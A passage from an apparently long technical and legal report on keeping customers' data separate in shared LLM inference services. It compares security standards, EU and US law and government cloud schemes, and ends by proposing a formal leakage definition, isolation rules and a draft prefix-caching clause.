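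Version 1.1 adds a domain called Model Security, with 13 controls. Virtualization Review reports that the Alliance's presentation includes "inference security" among its subjects, but the controls deal with matters such as the training pipeline, documentation, hostile inputs and file integrity. Neither I&S-06 nor any of the 13 mentions the KV cache, batching or several tenants sharing an engine. The closest is MDS-11, which requires a risk assessment of the model and the infrastructure that serves it. Its steps for auditors of cloud providers cover backup systems and availability, not whether an engine sends an answer to the wrong customer.

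MDS-10 requires continuous monitoring for sudden or unexpected changes in a model's predictions. Someone monitoring answers to very long prompts might have noticed that the answers had nothing to do with the question. But the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* gives "Not Applicable" as the specific guidance on this control for such providers.

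Control LOG-16 appears to contain an editing mistake. It requires organisations to log and monitor all of a model's outputs, but its steps for auditors of cloud providers are about synchronising clocks. An auditor who followed them literally would check timestamps without checking whether anyone monitors the outputs. The control before it, LOG-15, has the right steps, including confirming that tenants cannot accidentally access each other's input logs. That check would apply to a shared log store with the same weakness as the monitoring database in the SemiAnalysis tests.

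LOG-15 is also hard to reconcile with zero data retention, because it requires logging the content of inputs as well as their metadata. However, the steps for auditors include a warning against capturing sensitive customer data unless the service needs it. A provider with a strict no-storage promise would have to rely on this exception to the logging requirement.

The guidelines mention "prompt leakage in hosted models" as an example of a topic for staff training. Training is worthwhile, but it does not prevent leaks caused by bugs in memory management.

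### Other standards written for AI

NIST is working on overlays, which adapt the SP 800-53 controls to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five, covering generative models, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and developers. According to NIST, the project changed its name on October 20, 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

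None of NIST's control overlays for AI systems is ready. NIST originally aimed to publish a first draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026 it instead released an outline of the overlay on predictive AI, which covers systems that classify or forecast rather than generate text (NIST, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, 2026). In October 2026, after that fiscal year had ended, NIST's updated project page still listed only this outline and a concept paper from August 2025.

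The overlay on generative AI is meant for organisations that adapt and use a language model, so a provider that serves thousands of tenants from one engine is not its obvious audience. But the overlays draw on the existing catalogue, so NIST could close a gap with little new text by selecting SC-31 for shared inference and naming the prefix cache as a channel to analyse.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, including policies, responsibilities and the assessment of effects on people. Auditors can certify an organisation against it, but the certificate covers management and is not evidence that an inference engine keeps customers' data isolated in memory. ISO/IEC 27090 covers security threats to AI systems. EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Two other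 European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing a cybersecurity standard to support the EU AI Act.

AI security work concentrates on threats specific to AI, such as poisoned training data. A stale cache page is an ordinary memory fault in a program that runs a model. AI specialists, who look at the model, and cloud auditors, who look at virtual machines and networks, can easily miss it.

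### Three failures against the controls

The table shows how the controls apply to three failures described earlier: cache pages that still hold another tenant's data, cache timing that reveals another tenant's prompt, and a network partition left open between tenants. "Required" means the failure would clearly breach the control wherever an organisation has adopted it, even if the document itself is only advice. "Arguable" means an auditor could reasonably decide either way. "Absent" means the tenant-separation controls do not address the failure.

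| Document | Stale cache pages | Cache timing | Open network partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | Arguable: 8.10, information deletion | Absent | Required: 8.22, segregation in networks |
| ISO/IEC 27017:2026 | Arguable: 8.35, tenant segregation | Arguable: 8.35, if protection from other tenants includes inference | Required: 8.35, with 8.22 |
| SOC 2 (2017 criteria) | Arguable: CC6.1, access controls | Absent | Arguable: CC6.1 |
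| Cloud Controls Matrix | Arguable: IVS-06, tenant segregation | Absent | Required: IVS-06 |
| AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | Required: I&S-06, access to other tenants' data | Arguable: MDS-06, analysis of attacks on each model | Required: I&S-06, with I&S-03 on network connections |
| NIST SP 800-53, revision 5 | Required: SC-4, shared resources | Arguable: SC-31, outside every baseline | Required: AC-4, information flow |
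| PCI DSS 4.0.1, Appendix A1 | Arguable: A1.1.3, allocated resources | Absent | Required: A1.1.3, tested under A1.1.4 |

Some of these judgements are close. Under PCI DSS, a provider could argue that the stale pages were "allocated" to the customer who received them, although this would defeat the purpose of the rule. The "required" judgement for the AI Controls Matrix is based on the auditing steps, which explicitly mention other tenants' data, because the control itself mentions only tenants' access. MDS-06 applies only loosely to cache timing because it concerns threats to a particular model, whereas the leak comes from the engine.

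### Whether an auditor would notice

There is a good case that the general controls already cover inference. Every failure in the table except timing arguably breaches every document. Controls that describe an outcome also stay applicable longer than controls that describe a mechanism. ISO took 11 years to replace the first edition of its cloud standard, while the SGLang team fixed its memory flaws within weeks, over several releases. If ISO had written rules in 2015 for the technology of the time, they would not have mentioned a KV cache, but "resources used by different tenants" still applies to one.

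The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines instruct auditors to use professional judgement and adapt their procedures as the technology changes. An auditor who understands serving engines could therefore use I&S-06 to ask how the engine clears a cache page before reusing it, and could reject a network diagram as an answer.

AI-specific controls help with some known attacks. *Cross-Tenant Data Leakage in Shared LLM Infrastructure* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, describes how researchers at the security company Wiz reached other customers' private models and datasets on a large AI platform in 2024. They combined misconfigured Kubernetes software with model files in a format that can run code when loaded. MDS-13 in the AI Controls Matrix directly addresses the file format weakness by requiring secure model formats.

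The same post argues that most teams deliver "isolation" without validating it. It cites no survey to support "most", but the Wiz case shows why checking each control separately may not be enough. Each layer looked secure on its own, and the attackers got through the gaps between them. An auditor who checks network segregation, access control and container settings one at a time could approve all three and miss the same route.

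The more serious objection to relying on general controls is that an auditor has to know a failure is possible before looking for it. An auditor applying AIS-05, the AI matrix's control on security testing, to Cloudflare before the leak would have found that the company had tested the model before launch. The control would not have led the auditor to ask what happens when a prompt is longer than the cache. Cloudflare itself wrongly assumed that the engine would handle such prompts, and an outsider with a few weeks and a general checklist would probably have assumed the same.

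The three failures therefore need different remedies. An open partition clearly breaches most of these documents, and an auditor can find it with an ordinary network scan from a tenant's account, provided that the GPU network is in scope. Stale pages breach the better-worded controls, but finding them requires a test designed for the engine. For cache timing, even a well-informed auditor may have no control to cite. The most suitable one is in NIST's catalogue, but no baseline requires it.

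## What laws and government schemes require

Most of the main European and American laws require "appropriate" security, specify which company is responsible for it and set deadlines for reporting failures. None of the main laws mentions KV caches or batches. Rules on separating tenants appear mainly in the schemes governments use to choose their own cloud providers.

### Personal data in prompts

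The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a prompt contains information about an identifiable person. The "controller" decides why and how to use the data, and "processors" handle it on the controller's behalf. For example, a recruitment agency in Dublin might use software that ranks job applicants. The software company sends each CV to a shared inference endpoint, whose operator rents servers from a GPU cloud. The agency is the controller, the software company is its processor, and the operator and the GPU cloud are sub-processors.

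Under Article 28, the agency may use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees" of security. Its contract with the software company must require the company to follow the agency's instructions, help with breaches and allow audits. The software company needs the agency's authorisation to bring in the operator, and must impose the same data protection duties on it. If the operator fails to meet them, the software company remains fully liable to the agency. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, said in 2024 that controllers should have the identity of every sub-processor readily available. The agency should therefore be able to name the GPU cloud, even though the two have no contract.

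Article 32 of the GDPR requires the controller and each processor to provide security that suits the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. They must keep systems confidential and regularly test the safeguards, where appropriate to the risk. The article does not prescribe a method of separating tenants, but an operator that let unrelated customers share an unsalted prefix cache might struggle to defend that choice, because researchers have published the attack and vLLM already includes the defence. The operator could reply that its customers' prompts contain little personal data, or that separate caches would greatly increase its costs. Fines for breaching Articles 28 and 32 to 34 can reach €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

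### Cloud providers and financial firms

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers cloud providers directly, whether or not they handle personal data. It generally leaves out companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover, so some small GPU clouds are exempt. An inference endpoint very probably counts as a cloud service. The directive's introduction describes "shareable" computing resources as ones that many users access but where the provider carries out each user's processing separately. The more natural reading is that the legislators assumed customers would be kept separate, though a lawyer might argue that batching does not fit this description.

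A 2024 implementing regulation requires cloud providers to divide their systems into network zones according to risk, separate their networks from those of third parties, and keep administration on a dedicated network. The open management networks that SemiAnalysis found in GPU clouds would be hard to reconcile with the last requirement. The regulation covers separation inside a running program in much less detail.

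A provider must report a "significant" incident with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later. For a cloud provider, a loss of confidentiality is significant if the provider suspects malice, or if the loss affects more than 5% of the service's users in the EU or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller. An accidental leak between a few dozen tenants would usually fall below both thresholds.

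Financial firms have had to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) since January 2025. A bank that uses hosted inference remains fully responsible for its own compliance. Its contract with the operator must cover the confidentiality and integrity of its data. If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank must also have the right to inspect and audit the operator.

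DORA makes two allowances for shared services. If an audit would affect other customers' rights, the bank and the operator can agree on another form of assurance. The operator can also arrange one "pooled" penetration test for several financial firms where separate tests might harm its other customers. Both allowances are sensible because an auditor with free access to a shared engine could see other tenants' prompts. They also mean that a bank with an unrestricted right of inspection may instead receive a report that the operator commissioned.

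European financial regulators can supervise the largest suppliers themselves. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk and sets separate rules for the most capable models. It applies to providers who sell in the EU even if they have no office there (amended text in Osborne Clarke, 2026). The Act classes software that ranks job applicants as "high-risk". The company that makes the software is its provider, and an agency that uses it is its deployer.

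Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it resistant to errors and to outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to alter its outputs. The article also lists "confidentiality attacks" among the threats to address. It would clearly cover a co-tenant who changed a job applicant's ranking by corrupting the inference engine's memory. It is less certain to cover one who read a CV through cache timing, because that attack leaves the system's behaviour unchanged.

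These duties start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They were due to start in August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them, partly because the supporting standards were late. Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

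If the inference operator only hosts somebody else's model, it has no direct duty under Article 15. But if it supplies a high-risk system, Article 25 requires it to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added fines for breaching that obligation. A software company could use Article 25 to ask how the engine separates tenants, but Article 25 is also postponed until the high-risk rules start.

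Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The requirement has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, but according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only official standards would give them a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission had not yet requested any such standards by October 2026.

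The Code's security measures focus on preventing theft of model weights. A developer could protect its weights perfectly even on a service that mixes up customers' prompts. The developer keeps its duty under Article 55 when another company hosts the model.

| EU rule | Duty relevant to tenant isolation | Who bears it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 28 | Choose secure processors and bind them by contract | Controller; each processor for its own suppliers | In force |
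| GDPR, Article 32 | Provide and test appropriate security | Controller and every processor, including the host | In force |
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | Report breaches | Controller to the regulator and the people affected; processor to the controller | In force |
| NIS2 | Divide networks and report significant incidents | Cloud host, unless it is small | In force |
| DORA | Control technology suppliers | Financial firm; the host mainly through its contract | In force |
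| AI Act, Article 15 | Make high-risk systems resistant to errors and attacks | Provider of the AI system | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Protect the most capable models | Developer of the model | In force |

### One customer's data in another's answer

Suppose the operator in the Dublin example has the fault that affected Cloudflare, and part of an applicant's CV appears in an answer to an unrelated customer. How the rules apply to Cloudflare itself depends on its contracts, the content of the leaked prompts and any private notices it sent, none of which is public.

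The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, the unauthorised disclosure of personal data. A breach can be accidental and can involve data that the operator held only in memory, so the misdirected CV qualifies. A leak of code containing no personal data would not qualify, though it might breach a contract. The case for a breach is weaker if the engine read the CV's stale cache pages but the answer revealed nothing from them, because nobody outside received the data.

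A vulnerability becomes a breach only when it compromises somebody's data. An operator that learns of the late-write flaw in SGLang must fix it, but has nothing to report under the GDPR if it finds no sign that the flaw affected a request. Cache timing attacks are harder to classify. A competitor who uses one to confirm that an applicant's name was in a recent prompt has learned something personal, but the operator would probably never find out.

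The notices then pass along the chain:

1. The operator tells the software company "without undue delay" after it becomes aware of the breach. The GDPR sets no number of hours for this.
2. The software company tells the agency, again without undue delay.
3. The agency tells the Irish Data Protection Commission within 72 hours of becoming aware, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.
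4. If the risk is high, the agency also tells the applicants without undue delay.

According to the EDPB's guidance, an organisation is "aware" when it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. It may investigate briefly after a tip-off. If the operator reproduced the leak on September 9, as Cloudflare did, it would be aware that day at the latest. It should not wait to judge how serious the breach is, because the controller makes that judgement.

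If the operator told the software company that evening, and the software company told the agency at 10:00 on Thursday, September 10, the agency would have until 10:00 on Sunday, because a period set in hours includes weekends. The agency can send incomplete information first and add to it later.

The controller's deadline runs only from when its processor informs it. An early draft of the guidance counted from when the processor knew, but regulators dropped that approach. If an operator first told its customers on October 26, the agency's deadline would be October 29, seven weeks after the discovery. The agency would have done nothing wrong, but the operator would find it very hard to defend a 47-day delay as "without undue delay". The lack of a public announcement is not evidence of such a delay, because the GDPR requires the operator to tell the controllers, which it can do privately.

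The operator also has to work out which customers' prompts leaked, because they need the notice and may not be the ones who received the strange answers. Cloudflare said the data came from requests made to the same model shortly before, according to Digital Matters. An operator could use its records of times and servers to list the possible sources, even if it had stored no prompts. The list might be long, because the cache pages for a 700,000-token prompt can hold about 120 prompts of the average size in the traffic study described earlier, though one answer would quote only a little of that text.

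This can leave the agency knowing only that its data might have leaked. That may not count as awareness, but the agency has to investigate promptly. If the operator kept the faulty answer, it can search the text for the applicant's name. Under zero data retention, the operator may have to ask the customer that received the answer. If the agency cannot contact the affected applicants individually without disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead.

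The agency then assesses the risk. A name and a list of past jobs, sent to one company that agrees to delete them, might be unlikely to cause harm, and the EDPB accepts that a trustworthy recipient reduces the risk. But the recipient may have passed the answer to its own users or stored it in a log. The agency is excused from notifying the regulator only if risk is unlikely, so when in doubt it is safer to notify. A CV that mentions a disability or includes a passport number could create a high risk, and the agency would then have to tell the applicant too. It must keep an internal record of every breach, even those it does not report.

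These roles change if the operator uses the data for its own purposes. An operator that runs a chat service for consumers is normally the controller, so it has to notify the regulator itself. An operator may also be the controller for prompts it keeps for its own safety monitoring.

Other reporting duties can apply to the same event. A bank in the agency's position might have to report a major incident under DORA within four hours of classifying it, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it at the latest. White & Case (2026) notes that regulators in different member states can also take parallel enforcement action against a company over the same facts.

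The EU may relax the GDPR's rules on reporting breaches. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring notice to regulators only for breaches likely to result in a high risk (LexBlog, 2025). The agency's Sunday deadline would move to Monday, and many leaks of ordinary business text would no longer have to be reported to a regulator. The member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), so the 72-hour rule still applies.

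### Health data and federal agencies in the United States

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers American hospitals, health insurers and their "business associates", the companies that handle patient data for them. An inference operator that receives such data is a business associate and must sign an agreement to protect it. Federal guidance applies these rules even to a cloud company that stores only encrypted records and has no key. By the same reasoning, confidential inference would not exempt an operator from HIPAA, even if its staff could not read prompts.

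HIPAA's Security Rule requires both the hospital and the operator to analyse risks, control access and record activity. It has no general rule on separating a cloud provider's customers. Its only explicit isolation requirement is for clearinghouses, which convert medical bills between formats. A clearinghouse that is part of a larger company must keep its data from the rest of that company. In January 2025 the health department proposed requiring network segmentation and yearly penetration tests. Until a final rule takes effect, operators have much more freedom to choose their safeguards than the proposal would allow.

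HIPAA would allow far more time to report the leak in the Dublin example. The operator would have up to 60 days after discovery to tell a hospital, and the hospital up to 60 days to tell patients, though neither may delay unreasonably. Under HIPAA, an improper disclosure is presumed to be a breach unless the organisation shows a low probability that the data was compromised.

Federal agencies choose cloud services through FedRAMP, a programme that reviews a service's security once so that many agencies can rely on the result. The cloud provider must produce the evidence, and each agency decides whether to use the service. FedRAMP's traditional route applies NIST's control catalogue, including SC-4, the control on shared resources, for services at the Moderate level and above. FedRAMP's penetration testing guidance also requires testers to try attacking one tenant from another. These tests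 are useful for an inference service if the testers attack the inference engine as well as the web console.

FedRAMP launched a faster route called 20x in March 2025 and soon began prioritizing conversational AI services for federal workers. Providers show that they meet a set of "key security indicators", with automated checks where possible, instead of writing long descriptions. To meet them, providers limit network traffic and make it hard for an intruder to move between systems. In the late 2025 version, one indicator for Moderate services is that providers do not leave behind residual elements that could harm federal customers' data.

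Frequent automated checks can catch changes that a service makes between audits, but a check that only confirms a setting is on would not have caught the Cloudflare fault.

The Defense Department has stricter rules, which depend on how sensitive the data is. Impact Level 2 covers public or low-risk information, and Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information. At both levels, military users may share hardware with other customers if software separates them, but at Level 4 the provider must give evidence that this separation is strong. Level 5 covers more sensitive unclassified data and requires physical separation from tenants outside the federal government. Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret and requires dedicated infrastructure on a classified network.

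Level 5 bars an inference service from batching an Army unit's prompts with a bank's. The Army unit could still share an engine with another federal agency, because Level 5 requires only software separation between them. The prefix cache and the engine's bookkeeping could therefore still leak data between the two.

### Separation from tenants or from foreign governments

European government schemes also have to address the risk that a foreign government could order a cloud provider to hand over data. American law, for example, can require American companies to produce data they store abroad. A scheme can address this risk thoroughly and still do little about the risks from co-tenants.

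C5 is a catalogue of cloud security criteria from Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI. Its 2020 edition requires a provider to separate customers' data "securely and strictly" on shared physical and virtual resources, following a documented approach. The criterion covers processed as well as stored data, so it applies to a KV cache more naturally than most controls in international standards do. Another criterion requires the provider to separate customers' network traffic. On foreign law, C5 mainly requires disclosure. Providers must state where they process data and which jurisdictions apply, but they can be American companies.

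An auditor tests the provider against C5 and writes a report, much as for SOC 2. Since July 2025, German law has generally required clouds that process patient data for healthcare providers and public health insurers to have a C5 report covering a period of operation, or an accepted equivalent. The BSI circulated a draft of a new edition in 2025, so customers should check which edition a report uses.

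France's SecNumCloud, run by the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, requires "appropriate" partitioning between customers and limits non-European control of the provider. Under version 3.2, the provider must have its headquarters in the EU. No single non-European shareholder may own more than 24% of it, and all of them together may own no more than 39%. Non-European suppliers must be technically unable to access customers' data. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, qualified in December 2025 with a service built on Google's technology. Two French ministries sharing a qualified service would be well protected from an American court order, but the ownership rules would not stop one from using a timing attack on the other's prompts.

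The proposed EU cloud certification scheme, EUCS, would set three levels of assurance. The 2020 draft took much of its content from C5, including the requirement to separate customers' data. Later drafts added independence requirements at the top level, which France supported and several other governments opposed. A March 2024 draft removed them. No provider can hold an EUCS certificate until the Commission adopts the scheme.

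| Scheme | Separation from other tenants | Independence from foreign law |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Required through general controls, with tenant-to-tenant attacks in the testing guidance | No ownership rule |
| Defense Department, Level 5 | Physical separation from non-federal tenants; software separation between federal ones | US control of data and facilities |
| C5 (Germany) | Strict separation of stored and processed data | Disclosure only |
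| SecNumCloud (France) | "Appropriate" partitioning | Strict limits on ownership and access |
| EUCS (draft) | Similar to C5 | Removed from the 2024 draft |

The UK and Australia also specifically address tenant separation. The third of the UK's 14 cloud security principles, "separation between customers", advises buyers to check that a malicious or compromised customer cannot reach or affect another's data. It covers computing, storage and networks separately. The principle is guidance, so British companies don't have to follow it. Australia's security manual for government systems goes further for classified information. When software divides a physical server that handles Secret or Top Secret data, everything on that server must have the same classification and belong to the same security domain.

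## What a standard for inference would have to specify

A standard for shared inference would need to define tenant isolation, list the parts of the service it covers and set a limit on leakage. Several organisations have already published material that could go into such a standard.

### Existing proposals

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, has the most developed set of testable requirements for AI. Its AI Security Verification Standard, now at version 1.0, contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters, including infrastructure, access control and monitoring. Each requirement has one of three levels, and OWASP advises most production systems to aim for at least the second. The *Preface* to a working draft excludes "subjective or aspirational guidance" and accepts only requirements that someone can check by testing, inspection or audit. A requirement for "appropriate"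 separation, which several cloud standards contain, would probably not qualify. The draft's *Appendix A Glossary* gives timing and resource use in shared AI infrastructure as examples of covert channels.

In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) also released a new list of the ten main risks to language model applications. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a summary by the software vendor Respan, the entry on sensitive information treats timing and cache hits as ways data can leak. The list is meant to raise awareness, so it does not set a limit on such leaks.

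NIST (2026) has outlined the format of its planned overlays for AI. An overlay can change a control's wording, explain how to apply it, or recommend a value for a parameter that the control leaves open. This format would suit inference because a control could require leakage to stay below a limit and the overlay could recommend the limit. However, NIST assumes that organisations already meet its moderate baseline, which omits SC-31, the control on covert channels. The provisional list of controls for predictive AI also omits it, although NIST calls that list incomplete and invites proposals for new controls.

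The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has more than 45 partner organisations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic. Its *Addressing What's Next in Securing Enterprise AI* lists the coalition's four areas of work as supply chains, preparing defenders, risk governance and AI agents. None is specifically about tenant isolation, but the coalition would be a natural place to agree on rules because its partners run many of the largest inference services.

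Two other proposals cover part of the problem. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* tells auditors to check for policies on isolating tenants in shared clouds, but a policy is weak evidence that isolation works. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, defines confidential computing as protecting data in use inside a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment" (TEE). Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the consortium names AI inference as a key use. Confidential computing helps protect data from the operator, but an inference engine shared by tenants inside a TEE can still leak data between them.

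### A formal definition

The most precise definition comes from academic work by Sun and Xiao, who start from noninterference, a long-established idea in computer security. For two tenants, A and B, it means that nothing B does can affect what A observes. What A observes, called A's "view", includes the text of A's answers, the arrival time of each token, any errors, and A's bill. If one attacker controls several accounts, the view covers all of them.

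Answers and timings vary at random even when B does nothing, so the definition has to compare probabilities. For any two things that B might do, x and y, and any set S of possible views:

```
P(A's view is in S, if B does x) = P(A's view is in S, if B does y)
```

This condition covers all four parts of tenant isolation. If A could read or infer B's prompt, A's view would depend on that prompt. If B could alter or slow A's answers, A's view would depend on whether B did so.

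A relaxed version allows a small difference, ε:

```
| P(A's view is in S, if B does x) − P(A's view is in S, if B does y) | ≤ ε
```

The largest possible difference is the observer's "advantage", the measure Sun and Xiao use for cache attacks. If x and y are equally likely, an observer can guess correctly at most (1 + ε)/2 of the time. With ε = 0.05, that is 52.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

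### The problem of a shared queue

Suppose A and B share a server that handles one request at a time, in order of arrival, and each request takes 100 milliseconds. A's answer arrives after 100 milliseconds if B is idle, but after 200 if B's request arrived just before A's. A can always tell these two cases apart, so the advantage is 1. The server fails the strict definition and, for any useful ε, the relaxed one.

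Random variation in response times gives little protection. If response times have a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, A has an advantage of 0.68 after one request and 0.95 after averaging the times of four independent requests.

The server could meet the strict definition by giving each tenant fixed time slots, whether or not the tenant has anything to send. But if 32 tenants each used their slots 10% of the time, the server would be idle 90% of the time. A standard that required fixed slots would eliminate most of the savings from sharing the server.

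A better test separates B's load from the content of B's requests. Sun and Xiao compare two cases in which the victim, B, sends the same number of tokens, but the text matches a guess by the attacker, A, in only one of them. An ordinary queue passes this test because A's delay depends on the length of B's prompts, not their content. A shared prefix cache fails because a match reduces the work the server does.

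A standard could therefore have two rules. The content rule would limit A's advantage to ε when only the content of B's requests changes. The load rule would limit how much B can slow A while B stays within its quota. For example, B might be allowed to increase A's average time to first token by at most 50%, though the right percentage would depend on the service. The load rule is a new proposal and is not part of Sun and Xiao's definition.

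These rules would still let A learn when B is busy. Most companies could accept that, but a law firm working on a secret merger might not, and would then need dedicated servers.

Load is also not fully separate from content, because a prompt that asks for an essay gets a longer answer and creates more work than one that asks for a yes or no. Sun and Xiao avoid this by fixing the length of the victim's outputs, which a tester can do but a real customer usually cannot. Their theorems also exclude mixture-of-experts models, in which the text affects how long each step takes. An ε of zero is therefore unrealistic for many large models.

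Any stated ε also needs a time period and a limit on the attacker's requests. Otherwise an operator could quote the leakage from one request on a busy server, while a real attacker might send thousands of requests or wait until traffic is low. Sun and Xiao's definition covers everything the attacker sees while the victim's text could still be in the cache, within the service's rate limits and under any load.

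Small leaks can also add up. Suppose a secret is one of 100 equally likely texts that differ in up to four separate segments, and the service uses their content only for cache lookups. If the advantage for each segment is at most 0.01, Sun and Xiao's bound limits the attacker's chance of guessing the whole secret to 8.9%, compared with 1% without the attack. With an advantage of 0.1 per segment, the limit is about 80%, so the bound guarantees little protection.

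### Rules for each shared object

General cloud standards already require some separation of tenants at the level of machines and programs. Anuket's *Security*, part of a reference model for telecommunications clouds, requires network, data, memory and process isolation between tenants. A standard for inference has to be more specific, because one process can hold data from hundreds of tenants.

Yepic AI (2026), a company that makes video avatars, suggests a "tenant-isolation register". For each shared component, the register would list the mechanism that separates tenants, how it could fail, the evidence it produces and the test that shows it works. The table below takes a similar approach, but its rules are a new proposal that no standards body has adopted.

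| Object | Who it belongs to | Permitted sharing | When to clear it | What to do on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV cache pages | One request | None, except as cached prefixes | Before another request can read them | Reject the request, and keep its pages out of use until all writes have stopped |
| Cached prefixes | One tenant | A group whose members have agreed to share, or public text that the operator loads | At a published time limit, or when the tenant leaves | Compute the prompt from the start and store nothing for reuse |
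| Batches | Each row belongs to one request | Model weights and processing time | Discard temporary results after each step | Stop any request whose tenant or memory is uncertain |
| Adapters | The tenant that trained them | Only tenants that the owner has named | When the owner withdraws them, along with any KV cache computed with them | Return an error, and never substitute another tenant's adapter |
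| GPU memory | One engine while it runs | Only tenants of that engine | Before another customer's program starts | Keep the GPU out of service until a reset succeeds |
| Disks | One tenant, with its own encryption key | None | Destroy the key when the tenant leaves | Refuse to read or write without the right key |
| Logs and metrics | The tenant whose request produced them | Totals across many tenants | At the promised retention limit | Return nothing if a query does not identify the tenant |

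The last column deserves the most attention because error handling is easy to overlook. In the Cloudflare leak, SGLang rejected the overlong prompt but kept processing it. Clearing pages does not stop late writes, so the rule for KV cache pages also requires the engine to wait until all writes have stopped.

An engine could meet the clearing rule without overwriting every page. For example, it could record which request last wrote to each page and block any other request from reading it, except as a permitted cached prefix. The decode machine in the earlier example would have stopped after finding the right label on one page and the wrong labels on the other 10,937.

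An operator could also record which adapter served each request, along with the tenant, model and hardware. This would not prevent a mix-up, but it would help the operator find the affected customers afterwards. It is compatible with zero data retention because the record does not need to contain prompts or outputs.

The rule on metrics needs a minimum group size. If only two tenants share a server, either can subtract its own use from the total and learn the other's. Even in a large group, the total can reveal a lot about a tenant that accounts for most of the traffic.

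An operator would have to follow every row that applies to its service. Red Hat's *Designing multitenant GPU infrastructure* warns that a misconfigured scheduler can undermine even perfect hardware and network isolation.

### A sample clause on prefix caching

The following original draft clause shows how one row of the table could become a requirement. It draws on Sun and Xiao's advice to separate caches by groups of users who trust each other and to offer wider sharing only as an explicit choice.

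1. Scope: This clause applies to every operator that reuses results from one request to answer another. It covers prefix caches in memory and on disk, and caches of finished answers.
2. Default: The operator shall ensure that no tenant can reuse, or detect, a cache entry that another tenant created. The operator shall identify tenants by their authenticated accounts, and not by a label that a customer can choose freely.
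3. Customers with their own tenants: The operator shall accept an isolation key with each request and shall separate requests that carry different keys, even within one account. A customer that serves people or organisations who do not trust each other shall send a different key for each of them.
4. Exceptions: Tenants may share cache entries if every member of the group has agreed in writing, after the operator has told them what they could infer about each other. Any tenant may reuse public text that the operator itself has loaded, if the operator keeps it in the cache whether or not anyone uses it.
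5. Errors: If a component cannot identify the tenant or the isolation key, it shall compute the prompt from the start and store nothing for reuse.
6. Disclosure: For each model and platform, the operator shall publish the cache scope, the longest time that an entry can remain readable, and whether entries leave the server's memory. The operator shall give customers 30 days' notice before it widens the scope or lengthens that time. If a fault breaches this clause, the operator shall promptly tell every tenant whose entries it may have exposed.

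The clause does not mention salts, because they do not work for semantic caches. Addagada notes that they can still separate caches that store complete answers and match on identical text. An operator could use any method that achieves the result, including one invented later.

Paragraph 3 addresses resellers and applications that send many people's prompts through one account. KeyPooling, a study described by Promptfoo, which makes testing tools for AI applications, deliberately configured five gateways to pool their customers and found that the customers could reuse each other's cached prompts through two providers' interfaces. A provider could contractually require that the keys be sent but would find compliance hard to check.

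If a provider does not accept isolation keys, NVIDIA suggests putting a unique session identifier near the beginning of the prompt. The identifier acts as a salt for everything after it, so it must be hard to guess, but any full blocks before it can still match.

The exceptions are deliberately narrow. A system like CacheSolidarity, which allows some reuse between unrelated tenants, would need every tenant's consent. Addagada's proposal to share just a common preamble would qualify automatically only if the preamble were public and the operator kept it loaded. An application's confidential instructions would not qualify.

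Some large providers would not have to change much. Anthropic and Google Cloud already promise to separate caches at least by organisation or project, which probably satisfies paragraph 2. But Anthropic does not publish a maximum time for deleting cache entries, so it would have to set one under paragraph 6.

### Isolation levels

Customers don't all need the same separation, so a standard should define levels they can compare. *Improving Tenant Isolation*, guidance from the cloud security company Wiz, describes three ways providers can reduce the risk of one tenant reaching another. They can simplify the interfaces that tenants use, strengthen the barriers between tenants, or give each tenant its own copy of more components. The four levels proposed here mainly use the third.

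| Level | What the tenant gets | Adversary it addresses | Main remaining risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared engine | Separate caches, and the rules in the table of objects | A co-tenant who can only send prompts | Engine bugs and signals from load |
| 2. Separate engine | Its own engine and whole GPUs, in a virtual machine on a shared host | A co-tenant who exploits a bug in a shared engine | Escape from a virtual machine, and the shared network |
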